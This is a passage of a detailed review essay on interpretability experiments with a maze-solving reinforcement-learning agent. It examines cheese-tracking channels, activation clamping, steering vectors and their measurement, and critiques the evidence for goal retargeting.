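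The 40% should be compared with how often actually moving the cheese to B's position changes the most probable action. This rate would be below 100%. The mouse would often make the same turn, because the new position lies in the same direction or because the mouse was going to the corner anyway. Without knowing this rate, we can't tell whether 40% is most of the possible effect or only part of it.

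Individual examples fit the statistics from the first half of the study. When the borrowed channels came from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner, the mouse went to that spot. It mostly ignored channels from a maze with cheese in the bottom right and went to the top right instead, much as it tends to ignore real cheese far from the corner.

The results are less impressive when averaged over every free square instead of only the decision square. The researchers measured these averages using total variation distance, which is 0 if two sets of action probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. The averages for groups of eleven channels cover 30 mazes. In the second column, the cheese in maze B can be anywhere.

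| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |
| Channel 55 alone | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| Channel 52 alone, chosen at random | 0.06% | 0.06% |

The comparison between the columns is encouraging, because the position of the cheese in maze B matters for the cheese-tracking channels and hardly at all for the others. But if the eleven channels depended only on where the cheese is, the 0.88% would be zero. Instead, it is higher than the figure for random channels. Turner thought these results were somewhat weaker than he would expect if the hypothesis were right.

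The researchers offer two explanations for these small percentages. One, which seems right, is that an average over all squares hides changes concentrated in a few important places. In a corridor there is only one sensible way to go, wherever the cheese is. If the mouse reversed its choice at one square in a hundred and kept it everywhere else, the average change would be only 1%. This would explain why the percentages are so much lower than the 40% at decision squares.

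The other explanation, that they happened to pick channels with a large influence on behaviour, is not enough by itself. Channel 55 does have more influence than channel 52 in both columns, but a channel that carried only the position of the cheese would produce no change when the cheese stayed in the same place, however influential it was. A large influence can only magnify the effect of other information that the channel carries. That information may include walls close to the cheese, since each activation at this depth draws on a sizeable patch of the image, but the experiment did not separate the walls from other differences between the mazes.

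### From the position of the cheese to a direction of travel

The network has to turn the cheese's position into a move before the mouse can act on it. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a follow-up from July 2023, examines the last convolutional layer of the same n = 5 agent, much closer to the output. It began as a student project on an AI safety training course.

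The project started from two mazes that differ by a single piece of wall. To reach the cheese, the mouse has to go up in the first maze and right in the second. In the last convolutional layer, the activations of channel 121 add up to 36.7 on the first maze and 1.4 on the second. When the mazes were rotated, the sum was high only in the version where the route led up. Other channels in this layer behave similarly for other directions, such as channel 73 for right. Their activations are high only around the mouse, whereas those of the channels halfway through the network are high around the cheese.

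Channel 121 can also have high values when the mouse goes the wrong way. The project collected 1,000 large mazes with the cheese in its training region and 1,000 with the cheese elsewhere, all with the mouse at the decision square and a channel sum above 30. The route to the cheese led up in 99.5% of cases in the first group but only 39% in the second, where the route to the corner led up in the rest. The mouse's most likely move was up in at least 95% of cases in both groups. The last layers seem to convert a high value into an upward move whether or not the cheese is in that direction. Decision squares in the first group are closer to the cheese on average, which may explain part of the difference between the groups, and the project did not correct for this.

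To check that channel 121 causes the upward moves, the project zeroed it in 1,000 smaller mazes where the cheese was in the bottom-right corner and going up was rarely useful. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of these mazes, up from 40% without the edit. A channel that helps in training mazes can therefore hurt performance in others.

The project's hypothesis is that many components each push the mouse towards either the cheese or the corner, and that the last layers add up these pushes. The mouse then takes the route with the larger total. No single channel is decisive, and in one test maze the mouse would still have gone to the cheese after the project zeroed the sixteen channels that had seemed most important there. In what the author calls a wild guess, the conflict may have arisen because the mouse first learned to go to the corner and then began to learn to go to the cheese, and training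 stopped when the mouse was successful enough, before the older habit had disappeared.

### Whether the channels hold a goal or a belief

Mini and colleagues call the eleven channels goal representations. A commenter on their earlier write-up asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might simply encode a belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change the mouse's beliefs about the maze but need not change its motivation.

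The distinction matters for retargeting because Wentworth proposes changing the system's goal. If you give a friend the wrong address for a restaurant, you can send them almost anywhere in the city, but you haven't changed their goal of getting dinner.

Grietzer's answer was that several channels encode the position of the cheese, but each seems to start a computation that favours going to the cheese under slightly different conditions. He compared them to gates, each of which opens a different cheese-seeking process. Editing the channels gives this view some support. Edits to channels 55 and 88 have very similar effects, while edits to channel 42 seem to matter only in certain parts of the maze. Another method, which estimates how much each activation contributes to the output, also suggested that the later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently.

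Turner replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for a part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to some area of the maze. If the maze contains cheese, that area depends on where the cheese is. Channel 55 belongs to this part of the computation, so changing it changes the motivation. He added that any motivation must eventually be made of simple operations that are not motivations themselves, so people who first see one taken apart will naturally look at a piece that records the cheese's position and wonder where the motivation is.

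The commenter agreed that motivation has to reduce to simple operations, but did not expect edits to beliefs to give reliable control over more capable agents. An agent that makes complicated plans might respond to a false belief in many ways. It is hard to see which false belief would get it to put the red balls in the blue basket, or to pet every cat it can find. Editing its values might work if a separate part of the agent represents them, but the commenter thought agents trained by reinforcement learning might not have such a part. Turner agreed. He said he did not think retargeting the search in an artificial general intelligence was very practical, and that he was more interested in learning how training shapes motivation.

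Turner's definition is coherent, but it makes the maze result less relevant to Wentworth's proposal. The resampling experiment replaces one cheese position with another, and a mouse with a false belief about where the cheese is would behave the same way as a mouse with a new destination. Because the maze contains only one kind of object to pursue, there is no easy way to tell a false belief from a new destination. Researchers could use a maze with both cheese and another object, such as a red gem, and look for an edit that sent the mouse to the gem wherever it was while other activations continued to track the cheese's position. Finding such an edit would be much better evidence of an editable goal.

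### Whether the network searches

The mouse can navigate large mazes it has never seen, and it has no memory that would let it explore and backtrack. At each fork, the network has to choose well enough in a single forward pass, so it must compute something about which corridors lead where.

The network is unlikely to do this by anything like the A* search in the previous section. In the largest mazes, even the most direct route from the bottom-left corner to the top right takes 48 steps, and the network has only 15 convolutions. A search that extended its routes by one square per convolution would run out of layers well before the end. Other kinds of search may still be possible, because each position in the later, coarser grids covers several squares, and the final layers combine the whole image. But Turner considers it basically ruled out that this type of network would learn an explicit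 path-finding algorithm, because search is very awkward to build out of convolutions. Vendrov's point about recurrence also counts against it.

The mouse's behaviour is also odd for an agent that searches for the best route to one fixed goal. In one maze it is three squares from the cheese but walks to the top-right corner. In others it settles at neither the cheese nor the corner. Turner favours shard theory, which holds that training produces many drives rather than a single objective, and that these drives become stronger or weaker with the situation. The follow-up describes components that push the mouse toward different moves, which fits shard theory well, as its author agreed.

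But odd behaviour can also come from a search with an odd goal. Grietzer and Turner themselves describe one that might explain the effects of the two best-supported distances. Suppose the agent gets some value on every step for being near the top-right corner and a fixed bonus for reaching the cheese, discounts later rewards, and does not know that the cheese ends the game. It would then be more willing to go for cheese that was nearby or close to the corner. They doubt that this account would survive a detailed comparison with the mouse's behaviour, but had not made one. The effect of straight-line distance to the cheese would be harder to explain this way, but it also has the weakest evidence.

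Nobody in these studies traced what happens between the two layers they examined. Halfway through the network, at least eleven channels encode the position of the cheese. By the last convolutional layer, the network encodes a direction for the mouse to go. The seven convolutions after the halfway point might contain a compressed form of search or a large collection of learned rules about corridors and corners. Mini and colleagues say they do not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses any of the eleven channels. Wentworth's proposal needs a component that accepts arbitrary goals and plans for them, and these experiments therefore give no evidence of one.

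A commenter on the same write-up suggested a way to narrow this down. As long as the network is only decoding the picture, an edit that hides the cheese at some layer should have the same effect as removing it from the image. Researchers could repeat the edit at each later layer, and the layer where it stopped working would be where the network had begun to plan its moves. But the edit would also stop working at some layer if the network used learned rules to turn positions into directions, so the test could locate the change without showing that a search produced it.

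## Sending the agent to a chosen square by setting activations

The resampling experiment redirected the mouse by replacing channel activations with those from a maze with cheese somewhere else. Mini and colleagues also set activations by hand to encode a new position, which requires no second maze. Changing one activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the mouse to a square with no cheese on it, but success depended heavily on the square's location.

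### Setting one activation in channel 55

Turner suspected that moving the positive patch in channel 55, one of the eleven cheese-tracking channels, would move the mouse. (The team was recording predictions before its experiments, but he ran this one before he had written any down.) The edit has four steps:

1. Choose a target square in the maze.
2. Find the position in the channel's 16×16 grid that corresponds to the square.
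3. Run the network on the current image up to this layer, then set the activation at that position to +5.5.
4. Run the remaining layers as usual and sample the mouse's next move.

The researchers repeat steps 3 and 4 at every time step, clamping the same position while the mouse moves.

For step 2, they scale one grid linearly onto the other. Suppose we number the columns and rows of the maze grid from 0 to 24, starting at the top left, and want the mouse to go to column 17, row 8. Multiplying by 16/25 gives 10.88 and 5.12. If we round down, we set the activation at column 10, row 5. The next square to the left gives 10.24 and 5.12, so the edit for that square is identical. A 13×13 maze occupies columns and rows 6 to 18 of the maze grid, and its 169 squares share only 81 activations. The edit therefore targets a small area of the maze rather than an exact square.

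The value +5.5 is far higher than anything the cheese produces. In their earlier write-up, Mini and colleagues report that channel 55 is normally around 0.6 at the cheese, and that they use a value about nine times as high because it works better. The later layers might not have turned such an off-distribution activation into sensible moves.

The edits often sent the mouse to the chosen square. In three of the four examples the paper illustrates, the mouse walks to the target and ignores the real cheese. The earlier write-up opens with an animation that the team admits it selected to look cool, but it also shows edits to all eleven channels in the first three mazes the team generated at random. In one of those mazes, the mouse could not be retargeted.

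Mini and colleagues then applied the edits from their four examples to fourteen other mazes of the same size. In some of these, the mouse's most probable path did not change. The mouse was hardest to redirect to targets far from its usual route. When an edit failed, the mouse tended to go to the top-right corner instead. This failure is fairly benign because the mouse could still navigate and went where it often goes anyway.

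### Editing more channels

The edit also works on several channels at once. Mini and colleagues compared three versions:

| Edit | Channels | Value at the target in each channel |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 55 alone | 55 | +5.5 |
| The "effective" channels | 8, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 113 | +2.3 |
| All cheese-tracking channels | the seven above and 7, 42, 44, 99 | +1.0 |

The mouse followed the edit better when more channels were edited, even though the value in each channel was lower. The eleven-channel version worked best and was also less extreme than the single-channel version, at least in channel 55, where +1.0 is not far above the usual 0.6.

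The seven-channel version leaves out channel 42, which seems to affect the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. The team could not say when a positive value in this channel would steer the mouse strongly, and did not know how to use it reliably. Editing all eleven channels worked better than editing the seven, so the four extra channels may help even if they are weak or unpredictable alone. But the two versions also used different activation values, so the comparison can't establish that the extra channels made the difference.

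The researchers also tested whether the rest of channel 55 matters. Away from the cheese, its activations are mostly around −0.2. They replaced the entire channel with a flat grid of −0.2 and put +5.6 at the target. This edit steered the mouse about as well as the original one, so the edit does not depend on the pattern of negative values. The only apparent side effect was that the real cheese attracted the mouse slightly less, presumably because the flat grid erased the positive activations around it.

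### A score for each target square

Examples can't show how much of a maze is reachable, so Mini and colleagues needed a number for each square. They use the normalised path probability. If the only shortest path from the start s₀ to the target sₜ takes t steps, and aᵢ is the move that follows the path from square sᵢ, then the score is

P_path = (π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁))^(1/t),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a at square s. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves. If the target is the starting square itself, the score is the probability of doing nothing there.

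The root makes scores for near and far targets comparable. A mouse that makes the correct move with probability 0.9 at every square scores 0.9 whether the direct route has four steps or forty, even though it takes that route 66% of the time in the first case and only 1.5% of the time in the second.

However, the score can hide a wrong turn. Suppose a route has four steps, and the probabilities of the correct moves are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Their product is 0.073, so the mouse takes the direct route only about 7% of the time, but the score is the fourth root of that product, 0.52.

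On longer routes the gap is wider. Suppose the target is twenty steps away, the first nineteen steps lead towards the top-right corner, and the last one turns off into a side corridor. The unedited mouse might make each of the first nineteen moves with probability 0.99 and the last with probability 0.01. It would take the direct route less than 1% of the time, yet the score would be 0.79. A mouse heading for the corner can therefore score well on squares just off its route that it almost never visits. It scores even better on squares along the route, because it has to walk through them and the score doesn't depend on whether it stops there.

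The measure can also be too harsh, because it counts only the direct route. In the four-step example, suppose the mouse has a 10% chance of making the correct move at the last square before the target, and otherwise does nothing. The image stays the same, so it has another 10% chance at the next time step. Over twenty attempts, it has an 88% chance of reaching the target. If it turns into another corridor instead of doing nothing, it may never come back, but the score is 0.52 in both cases.

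A commenter on Mini and colleagues' earlier write-up suggested a general way to measure the effects of edits that would distinguish these cases. The agent has no memory, so its movements form a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for its next square depend only on its current one. The researchers already run the network at every square to map its behaviour. They could put the resulting probabilities in a table and multiply the table by itself repeatedly to find where the mouse is likely to be after many steps. The same table would give the chance that an edited mouse reaches a target within, say, a hundred steps. That number would be much easier to interpret as a success rate than the path score used in the published results.

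### How the results vary with place and maze size

Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from 100 mazes to reduce variance, then computed the score with the edit aimed at each free square in turn. For comparison, they placed real cheese on each target and left the network unedited.

In 13×13 mazes, the average score over all free squares was 0.647 for channel 55 alone and 0.695 for all eleven channels. The difference in scores is slight, as the paper says, but it compounds over a route. The mouse would take a ten-step route directly 1.3% of the time if every square scored 0.647, and 2.6% of the time if every square scored 0.695. These percentages don't estimate the mouse's actual success rate, because an average can combine very different squares. If half the squares scored 0.95 and half scored 0.35, the average would be 0.65, but the mouse would take a ten-step route directly about 60%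 of the time to a high-scoring square and almost never to a low-scoring one.

More seriously, the paper doesn't give an average for the unedited network. It presents the unedited scores in a heatmap, with high values along the way to the top-right corner, and in a ratio of edited to unedited scores. Without that average, we can't tell how much of the 0.647 is due to the edit. The side corridor example suggests that the unedited average could be fairly high too.

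Placing real cheese on the target gave higher scores than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has undiscovered cheese-seeking mechanisms besides the eleven channels. That is plausible, especially since they chose the channels by eye. But real cheese affects a whole patch of activations in each channel, up to 10×10 positions when the cheese is in the middle of the image, while the edit sets only one. Part of the gap might therefore come from the crudeness of the edit, even if the channels are the right ones. To help separate the two explanations, one could copy all the activations in the eleven channels from a maze with cheese at the target, as in the resampling experiment, and compute the same score.

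The edits work less well for targets farther from the top-right path, the route from the mouse's starting square to the top-right corner. Real cheese also attracts the mouse more strongly from some squares than from others. With the seven-channel edit, the average score is about 0.9 for targets on the path, below 0.3 for targets about 25 steps away, and around 0.2 for the furthest ones. The scores for distant targets are noisier because only large mazes have squares that far from the path.

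The unedited network's scores also fall with distance, so Mini and colleagues divided the edited score by the unedited one. The ratio was above 1 at every distance, so on average the edit made the direct route more probable. For distant targets this may make no visible difference. If an edit raised the score for a twenty-step route from 0.2 to 0.3, the direct route would become more than three thousand times as probable, but its probability would still be less than one in ten billion.

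Scores also fall as mazes get larger, for all three versions of the edit. The team had wondered whether size helped, because the largest of the three random mazes in the earlier write-up seemed easier to retarget. Larger mazes contain more squares that are far from the top-right path, which may account for much of the decline, but the paper does not separate the effect of size from the effect of distance.

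*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* describes direction channels near the output that may help explain the failures far from the corner. An edit halfway through the network can change where the cheese seems to be, but it doesn't remove any preference for the corner in the later layers.

### How much the design of the measurements matters

Removing the cheese made retargeting easier in one respect. In an ordinary maze, the unedited channels still carry the position of the real cheese, which can weaken the edit. Without the cheese, the edit had to overcome only the mouse's attraction to the corner and any other habits. The illustrated examples show that an edit can redirect the mouse even when real cheese is present, but the averages don't measure how often this happens. Someone retargeting a deployed agent would usually face the harder case, in which the old goal is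 still in view.

The researchers also tuned the strength of the edits by hand, trying a range of values on a single maze, the one generated from seed 0 (a seed is the number that determines a maze's layout). Because they used only one maze out of a hundred, they had little room to fit the values to the test mazes. The values may well be too high or too low for other mazes, in which case the reported scores underestimate how well the edits can work.

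The averages for 13×13 mazes are more likely to be skewed by tuning, because seed 0, the maze used for tuning, appears to be that size. The paper's appendix shows only eight 13×13 mazes among the first hundred seeds. If the averages come from those eight, they include the tuning maze, and a difference of 0.048 between two edits could depend on a few layouts. The finding that more channels work better is more reliable, because it holds across maze sizes.

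All the measurements come from the n = 5 network. Mini and colleagues did not repeat the retargeting experiment on the fourteen networks trained with other cheese regions. An agent trained with cheese in a larger region might respond to edits further from the corner. If it did, the limit would come from where the cheese was placed during this agent's training and not from the method, but if it didn't, that explanation would be less likely.

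### What readers predicted beforehand

Shortly before the team published its first results, Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, invited readers to predict them in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023). He promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive, and asked readers not to treat the fact that he was sharing them as evidence. One question was whether the team could easily send the mouse to a range of destinations, in at least 75% of random mazes, by editing at most a given share of the activations by hand. Five readers gave probabilities:

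| Reader | At most 0.01% (3 activations) | At most 0.1% (32) | At most 1% (327) | At most 10% (3,276) | Not possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 20% | 22% | 25% | 75% |
| B | 35% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 7% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 25% | 35% | 15% |
| D | 40% | 62% | 65% | 80% | 20% |
| E | 1% | 10% | 30% | 90% | no answer |

The five forecasts differ in the question asked and in what the readers already knew. Readers B and C answered a version of the question without the 75% requirement. Reader A had already talked to the team about its results and tried not to use that information. Reader E had been studying an agent trained on another Procgen game.

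Editing channel 55 changes one activation, about 0.003% of the total, and editing all eleven channels changes about 0.03%. The median reader estimated a 15% chance of success with at most three activations and a 20% chance with at most 32. Most readers therefore seem to have underestimated how much a very small edit could do.

It is less clear whether the prediction came true, because Mini and colleagues never counted the mazes in which they could reach a range of destinations, and the answer depends on what counts as a range. The edit may well have met the 75% requirement if destinations near the top-right path are enough, but it probably did not if they have to be spread over the whole maze, since the scores for distant squares are so low. Reader A, who thought success in 75% of mazes was unlikely, anticipated this problem. They expected a channel representing the cheese to be easy to edit,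 but doubted that it would trigger a general cheese-finding process in other quarters of the maze.

Another reader made a more precise prediction about the largest mazes. They were 75% confident that the team would not find a way to send the mouse to the top-left or bottom-right corner at least a third of the time by editing less than 10% of the activations. The mouse also had to arrive within the number of steps it usually took to reach cheese in the top-right corner. When a commenter on the earlier write-up asked about these two corners, Turner guessed that editing about eleven activations would work about 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right. By those guesses, the prediction was wrong about the top-left corner but correct about the other. However, Turner said he had not run the statistics, and his guesses did not include a step limit.

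The later measurements don't settle this either, because they group squares by distance from the top-right path rather than by corner. In some mazes, that path runs up the left side and passes near the top-left corner, which might be why Turner found that corner easier.

Readers did better when asked more generally whether at least some influences on the mouse's decisions would take an obviously interpretable form, such as a positive activation that marks where the mouse is trying to go. Readers A, C, D and E gave this 65%, 50%, 90% and 90%. Reader B gave 99% if detecting the cheese in an early layer counted, and 15% if the activation had to be among the inputs to the final layers. Channel 55 is a good example of an interpretable influence, but it is halfway through the network, between B's two cases.

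Opinions differed more on whether the team could change the mouse's goal without affecting its general ability to solve mazes. A, C, D and E put the probability at 25%, 30%, 60% and 80%. The successful edits suggest that this is possible for some targets, since the mouse still found its way through the corridors to a place it would not otherwise have gone. B gave about 12%, but only for something "more nontrivial than editing where it perceives the cheese". Clamping the activation may do exactly that, so its success does not count against B's prediction.

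The questionnaire also asked whether the team would conclude that further training was more promising than editing for making the mouse more or less likely to go to the cheese. C, D and E gave this probabilities of 60%, 70% and 95%. The published experiments don't include that comparison, so they don't show whether brief extra training would have sent this mouse to the bottom-right corner more reliably.

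## Steering the agent with the cheese vector and the top-right vector

A researcher who redirects the mouse by clamping channel 55 has to know which channel to edit and where in it the target lies. Making a steering vector needs only two images that differ in one respect. Mini and colleagues tried steering vectors before they knew of the eleven cheese-tracking channels. Their first vector makes the mouse ignore the cheese, and the second draws it to the top-right corner.

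### Computing and subtracting the cheese vector

Let A(m, c, s) be the 32,768 activations halfway through the network when the maze is m, the cheese is at c and the mouse is at square s. The cheese vector is

v_cheese = A(m, c, s₀) − A(m, ∅, s₀),

where s₀ is the starting square at the bottom left and ∅ means that the maze has no cheese. On every later forward pass in that maze, the edit adds α times this vector to the activations. The researchers mostly set α to −1, which subtracts the vector once. They tried to find a better value, but it made no appreciable difference.

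Subtracting the cheese vector was the first edit the team tried. Turner took the idea from earlier work on "truth vectors", tried it at every available layer, and chose the layer where the result looked interesting. He later recalled that the vector didn't really work at the others, so the published results describe the most favourable layer rather than a typical one.

To see what an edit does, the team runs the network with the mouse at each free square and draws an arrow there. The arrow's horizontal part is P(right) − P(left) and its vertical part is P(up) − P(down). If the probabilities are 0.7 for right, 0.1 for left, 0.03 for up, 0.07 for down and 0.1 for doing nothing, the arrow is (0.6, −0.04), which points almost straight right. A very short arrow can mean that the mouse is about equally likely to go left or right, or that it will probably stay where it is. Many of the claims about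 individual mazes come from comparing these maps of arrows by eye.

Mini and colleagues measured the effect of the cheese vector at the decision squares of 100 mazes. The median probability of the step towards the cheese was 0.81 before the edit and 0.03 after it. The probability of the step towards the top-right corner rose substantially, and the other moves stayed about as likely as before. The edited mouse therefore took the other route instead of hesitating at the fork. The probability of stepping towards the cheese noticeably increased in only one maze, by 0.005.

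### Why subtraction is not quite the same as removing the cheese

With the mouse on the starting square, subtracting the vector simply restores the activations without cheese. But the team computes the vector once, with the mouse at s₀, and then subtracts it wherever the mouse goes. At another square s, the edited activations are

A(m, c, s) − A(m, c, s₀) + A(m, ∅, s₀),

which equals A(m, ∅, s) only if the cheese changes the activations by the same amount whether the mouse is at s or at s₀.

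Suppose the cheese raises some activation from 0.2 to 0.8 when the mouse is at the start, so the vector's entry for that activation is 0.6. When the mouse is right next to the cheese, the same activation might be −0.1 without the cheese and 0.3 with it. Subtracting 0.6 from 0.3 gives −0.3, not −0.1, so the later layers receive a different value than they would if the cheese were absent.

How often this happens depends on how much of the maze each activation in the layer can respond to. The cheese can influence only a patch of each channel, so about 60% to 90% of the entries in a cheese vector are exactly zero. The mouse's influence is just as local. If the cheese affects an activation but the mouse can't affect it from either its current square or the starting square, subtracting the vector returns that activation to exactly its no-cheese value.

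Each activation depends on roughly seven maze squares in every direction, so no activation depends on both the mouse and the cheese once they are more than about fifteen squares apart horizontally or vertically. In the largest mazes, subtracting the cheese vector can therefore be identical to removing the cheese for much of the journey. In a 13×13 maze, the mouse is never that far from the cheese, so the edit always differs at least slightly from removing the cheese.

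In the mazes from seeds 0 and 12, subtracting the cheese vector gives almost the same map of arrows as running the unedited network with no cheese in the maze. The two maps differ in seed 7, a simple U-shaped maze, apparently one of the smallest, where the mouse is always close to the cheese. Mini and colleagues found such differences in a few mazes and concluded that hiding the cheese is an important but incomplete approximation of what the vector does. They did not make the comparison across all hundred mazes or record the probabilities at the decision squares with the cheese actually removed, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 0.81 to 0.03 to expect from hiding the cheese alone.

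### Random changes of similar size

The team worried that they might be suppressing cheese-seeking just by disturbing the network. As a control, they instead added random numbers similar in magnitude to the cheese vector's entries. The arrows shrank and scattered, and the policy became somewhat incoherent. The cheese vector's effect therefore depends on its direction, not only its size.

The control has a weakness. Random numbers spread over the whole layer would disturb the network's representation of every corridor at once, while a cheese vector leaves most positions unchanged. A fairer test would confine the random numbers to the positions that the cheese vector changes. The team's results also include a gentler control, in which they took the cheese vector computed in seed 0 and subtracted it in seed 3, where the cheese was somewhere else. This vector had the right size and the usual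 structure but was applied in the wrong place, and it had no visible effect.

### The top-right vector

A member of the team objected that if adding and subtracting activations was so powerful, more than one vector should work in the maze. Turner agreed. He had looked for others in January 2023 and failed, and he decided he would become much more pessimistic if he couldn't find a second one within a day. After five minutes of thought, he had a first idea that he gave a 30% chance of working, and it worked.

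The idea came from something Grietzer had noticed. In many mazes the highest square that the mouse can reach on the right-hand side is some way below the actual corner. When the reachable square is closer to the corner, the mouse is more inclined to go there. Turner therefore took a maze m and made a second version, m′, with a corridor opened up to the extreme top right. The cheese stays where it is and the mouse is at the start in both:

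v_top-right = A(m′, c, s₀) − A(m, c, s₀).

(The formula printed in the paper reverses the order of the mazes and omits the cheese from one, but the paper's illustration and Turner's description match the version here.) The corner has to be connected to the rest of the maze, because Turner found that opening an isolated square there was not enough.

In seed 0, the unedited mouse often settles in a dead end well below the top-right corner, but with the top-right vector added, it goes all the way up. Most of the change is in the upper right quarter of the maze. Adding the vector also raised the probability of heading for the corner at the decision squares of the 100 test mazes. The vector usually had less effect in small mazes and none in seed 1, and Turner did not know why.

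He also tried a range of coefficients in seed 0:

| Coefficient α | Effect on the mouse in seed 0 |
|---|---|
| −1 | Almost none |
| 0.5 | Slightly more attraction to the top right |
| 1 | Strong attraction to the top right |
| 5 | Goes up instead of down in the right-most column |
| 10 | Still mostly sensible, with more upward moves in the right-most column |
| 20 | Much more likely to go down or left at every square |

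Turner describes the vector as a dial, with half the vector adding a little attraction and one or two times the vector adding more. The table supports this only in part. Increasing the strength from 1 to 10 changes little, though it is striking that the mouse can still navigate at ten times the natural strength. The edit stops being useful somewhere between 10 and 20, and by 20 the action probabilities are badly disrupted. These observations come from one maze.

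### Which vectors work in other mazes

A cheese vector works in another maze only if the cheese is in nearly the same place. The vector from seed 0 also makes the mouse ignore the cheese in seed 795, which has different walls but cheese at the same position. The team estimates that the transfer works when the cheese is up to about two squares away, horizontally and vertically. The vector seems to depend on the position of the cheese and hardly at all on the walls. Some tolerance is unsurprising, since two maze squares are only a little more than one position in the channel grid.

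The top-right vector transfers between mazes more easily than the cheese vector. The one from seed 0 takes the mouse to the top-right corner in seed 2. In seed 28 the mouse doesn't quite reach the corner, and the vector works more like an instruction to go up and then right. Vectors from small mazes can have odd effects in large ones. When Turner added the vector from seed 1 in the much larger maze of seed 60, the mouse navigated competently to the middle.

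One commenter on Turner's post suggested that transfer makes sense if the vector helps the network choose between its existing habits or decide how heavily to weigh them. The later layers would then work out a route from the walls of each maze, so the vector would not have to contain one.

But the two vectors may differ less than they seem to. The cheese can be anywhere, whereas the top-right corner is in the same part of the image in every maze of the same size. So even if each vector worked at only one place in the image, the cheese vector would fail in most mazes while the top-right vector would succeed in many. The mouse's trip to the middle of seed 60 is consistent with this. Small mazes sit in the centre of the padded grid, so if the corridor that Turner opened in seed 1 was also near the centre, the vector from that maze would mark that spot and not the corner of the larger maze. One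 could test this by computing the vector in a small maze, shifting it across the grid to the corner of a large one, and seeing whether the mouse goes there.

### Why each vector works in only one direction

Adding the cheese vector with α = +1 barely changed the probability that the mouse would head for the cheese at the decision squares. This contradicted the team's first hypothesis, that the vector carried a general desire for cheese and that adding it would make the mouse keener. Subtracting the top-right vector likewise failed to make the mouse less interested in the corner, and Turner wrote that he wished he knew why.

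Grietzer proposed that the cheese vector changes what the network detects at one place in the image. Subtracting it would signal to later layers that nothing is there. Adding it would strongly signal cheese, which has no further effect if the network already detects the cheese clearly. A commenter similarly suggested that adding the top-right vector creates the illusion of a path to the corner, while subtracting it does nothing because there was no path to remove.

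The arithmetic supports part of this. In a maze without cheese, with the mouse on the starting square, adding the cheese vector gives exactly the activations of the maze with cheese, so the mouse must behave as if the cheese were present. Likewise, subtracting the top-right vector in the maze with the open corridor gives exactly the activations of the maze with the corridor closed. Both vectors can therefore work whether added or subtracted, provided the maze starts in the right condition. The only thing left to explain is why the network hardly reacts when the cheese vector is added in a maze that already has cheese, or when the top-right vector is subtracted in a maze where the corridor is already closed.

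Another commenter was not convinced. They thought the network would use the presence of a path mainly to compute something like an affinity for the top right, and that subtracting an affinity should weaken the attraction whether or not a path exists. If so, the failure of subtraction suggests that the chosen layer is closer to representing the path than the affinity. The same edit might behave differently nearer the output, but this is hard to test because Turner recalled that the cheese vector fails at other layers. The commenter also suggested feeding the next few layers a + t·v for many values of t and recording how their output changes. If the output levels off just above the normal amount of cheese, Grietzer's explanation is probably right.

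The asymmetry isn't universal either. In the n = 6 network, which was trained with a slightly larger cheese region, adding the cheese vector did make the mouse more attracted to the cheese in seed 0. Turner says the two networks otherwise respond to the vector in extremely similar ways. Perhaps the cheese in that maze had not yet reached its full influence on the n = 6 network, but one maze is weak evidence.

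### Using both vectors at once

The team also combined the two edits, subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector in the same forward pass. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the extreme top right. The team had expected the vectors to interfere with each other, but Turner describes their effects as roughly additive. The paper claims only that the vectors "sometimes" do not interfere.

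A commenter put the claim into a form that researchers could test. Let d(p, q) be the change in the network's output when it receives p times the cheese vector and q times the top-right vector. The effects are additive if

d(p, q) = d(p, 0) + d(0, q).

So far this seems to hold approximately when p is negative, q is positive and neither is too large. The network does not respond linearly, however. In a linear network, adding a vector would have the opposite effect to subtracting it, but here one of the two does almost nothing.

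The pair was also a fairly easy case. The two edits push the mouse in compatible directions, since a mouse that ignores the cheese usually heads for the corner anyway. The vectors also change mostly different activations when the cheese is far from the corner. A harder test would use cheese close to the corner, or two vectors that steer the mouse to different places.

### The check on the other networks

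Turner had avoided looking at the other fourteen networks so that he could make honest predictions about them. He gave an 80% chance that the cheese vector would visibly work in at least seven. By "work" he meant roughly that, in a maze where the agent normally goes to the cheese, subtracting the vector would greatly reduce the number of arrows pointing towards the cheese.

It worked in nearly all of them, and he concluded that he had been a bit too pessimistic. The n = 1 network is a trivial case, because it trained with the cheese always in the corner square and never goes out of its way for it. The n = 2 network rarely moves towards the cheese, so the result is ambiguous. The effect was less clean for n = 14, where the unedited agent runs to the cheese from across the maze and the edited one weakly avoids it. An agent that simply couldn't see the cheese wouldn't be expected to avoid it,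 so the vector seems to overshoot in this network. Turner thought a smaller coefficient might be better there.

Turner only had to load a different network and run the same code, so the cheese vector's success is not a quirk of the n = 5 agent. But all these networks share the same design, training algorithm and kind of maze, and he judged the results by looking at arrows. He did not report the same check for the top-right vector.

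### Whether the vectors change perception or values

Turner introduced these edits as a way of modifying an agent's goals, and called the vectors "motivational". A commenter offered another reading, in which they change what the network perceives and leave its values alone. Suppose the agent values squares by how far up and to the right they are, and values cheese as well, so that a destination with coordinates (x, y) is worth

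x + y + 10 if it has the cheese, and x + y if it doesn't.

Suppose the best reachable square on the right is (12, 5), worth 17, and the cheese is at (4, 6), worth 20. The agent goes to the cheese. Adding the top-right vector then makes the agent register a path up to (12, 12), which is worth 24, so it heads there instead. The edit has redirected the agent without changing the formula. The commenter thought this was the most obvious interpretation, because the two mazes used to compute the vector differ in whether they have a path to the corner.

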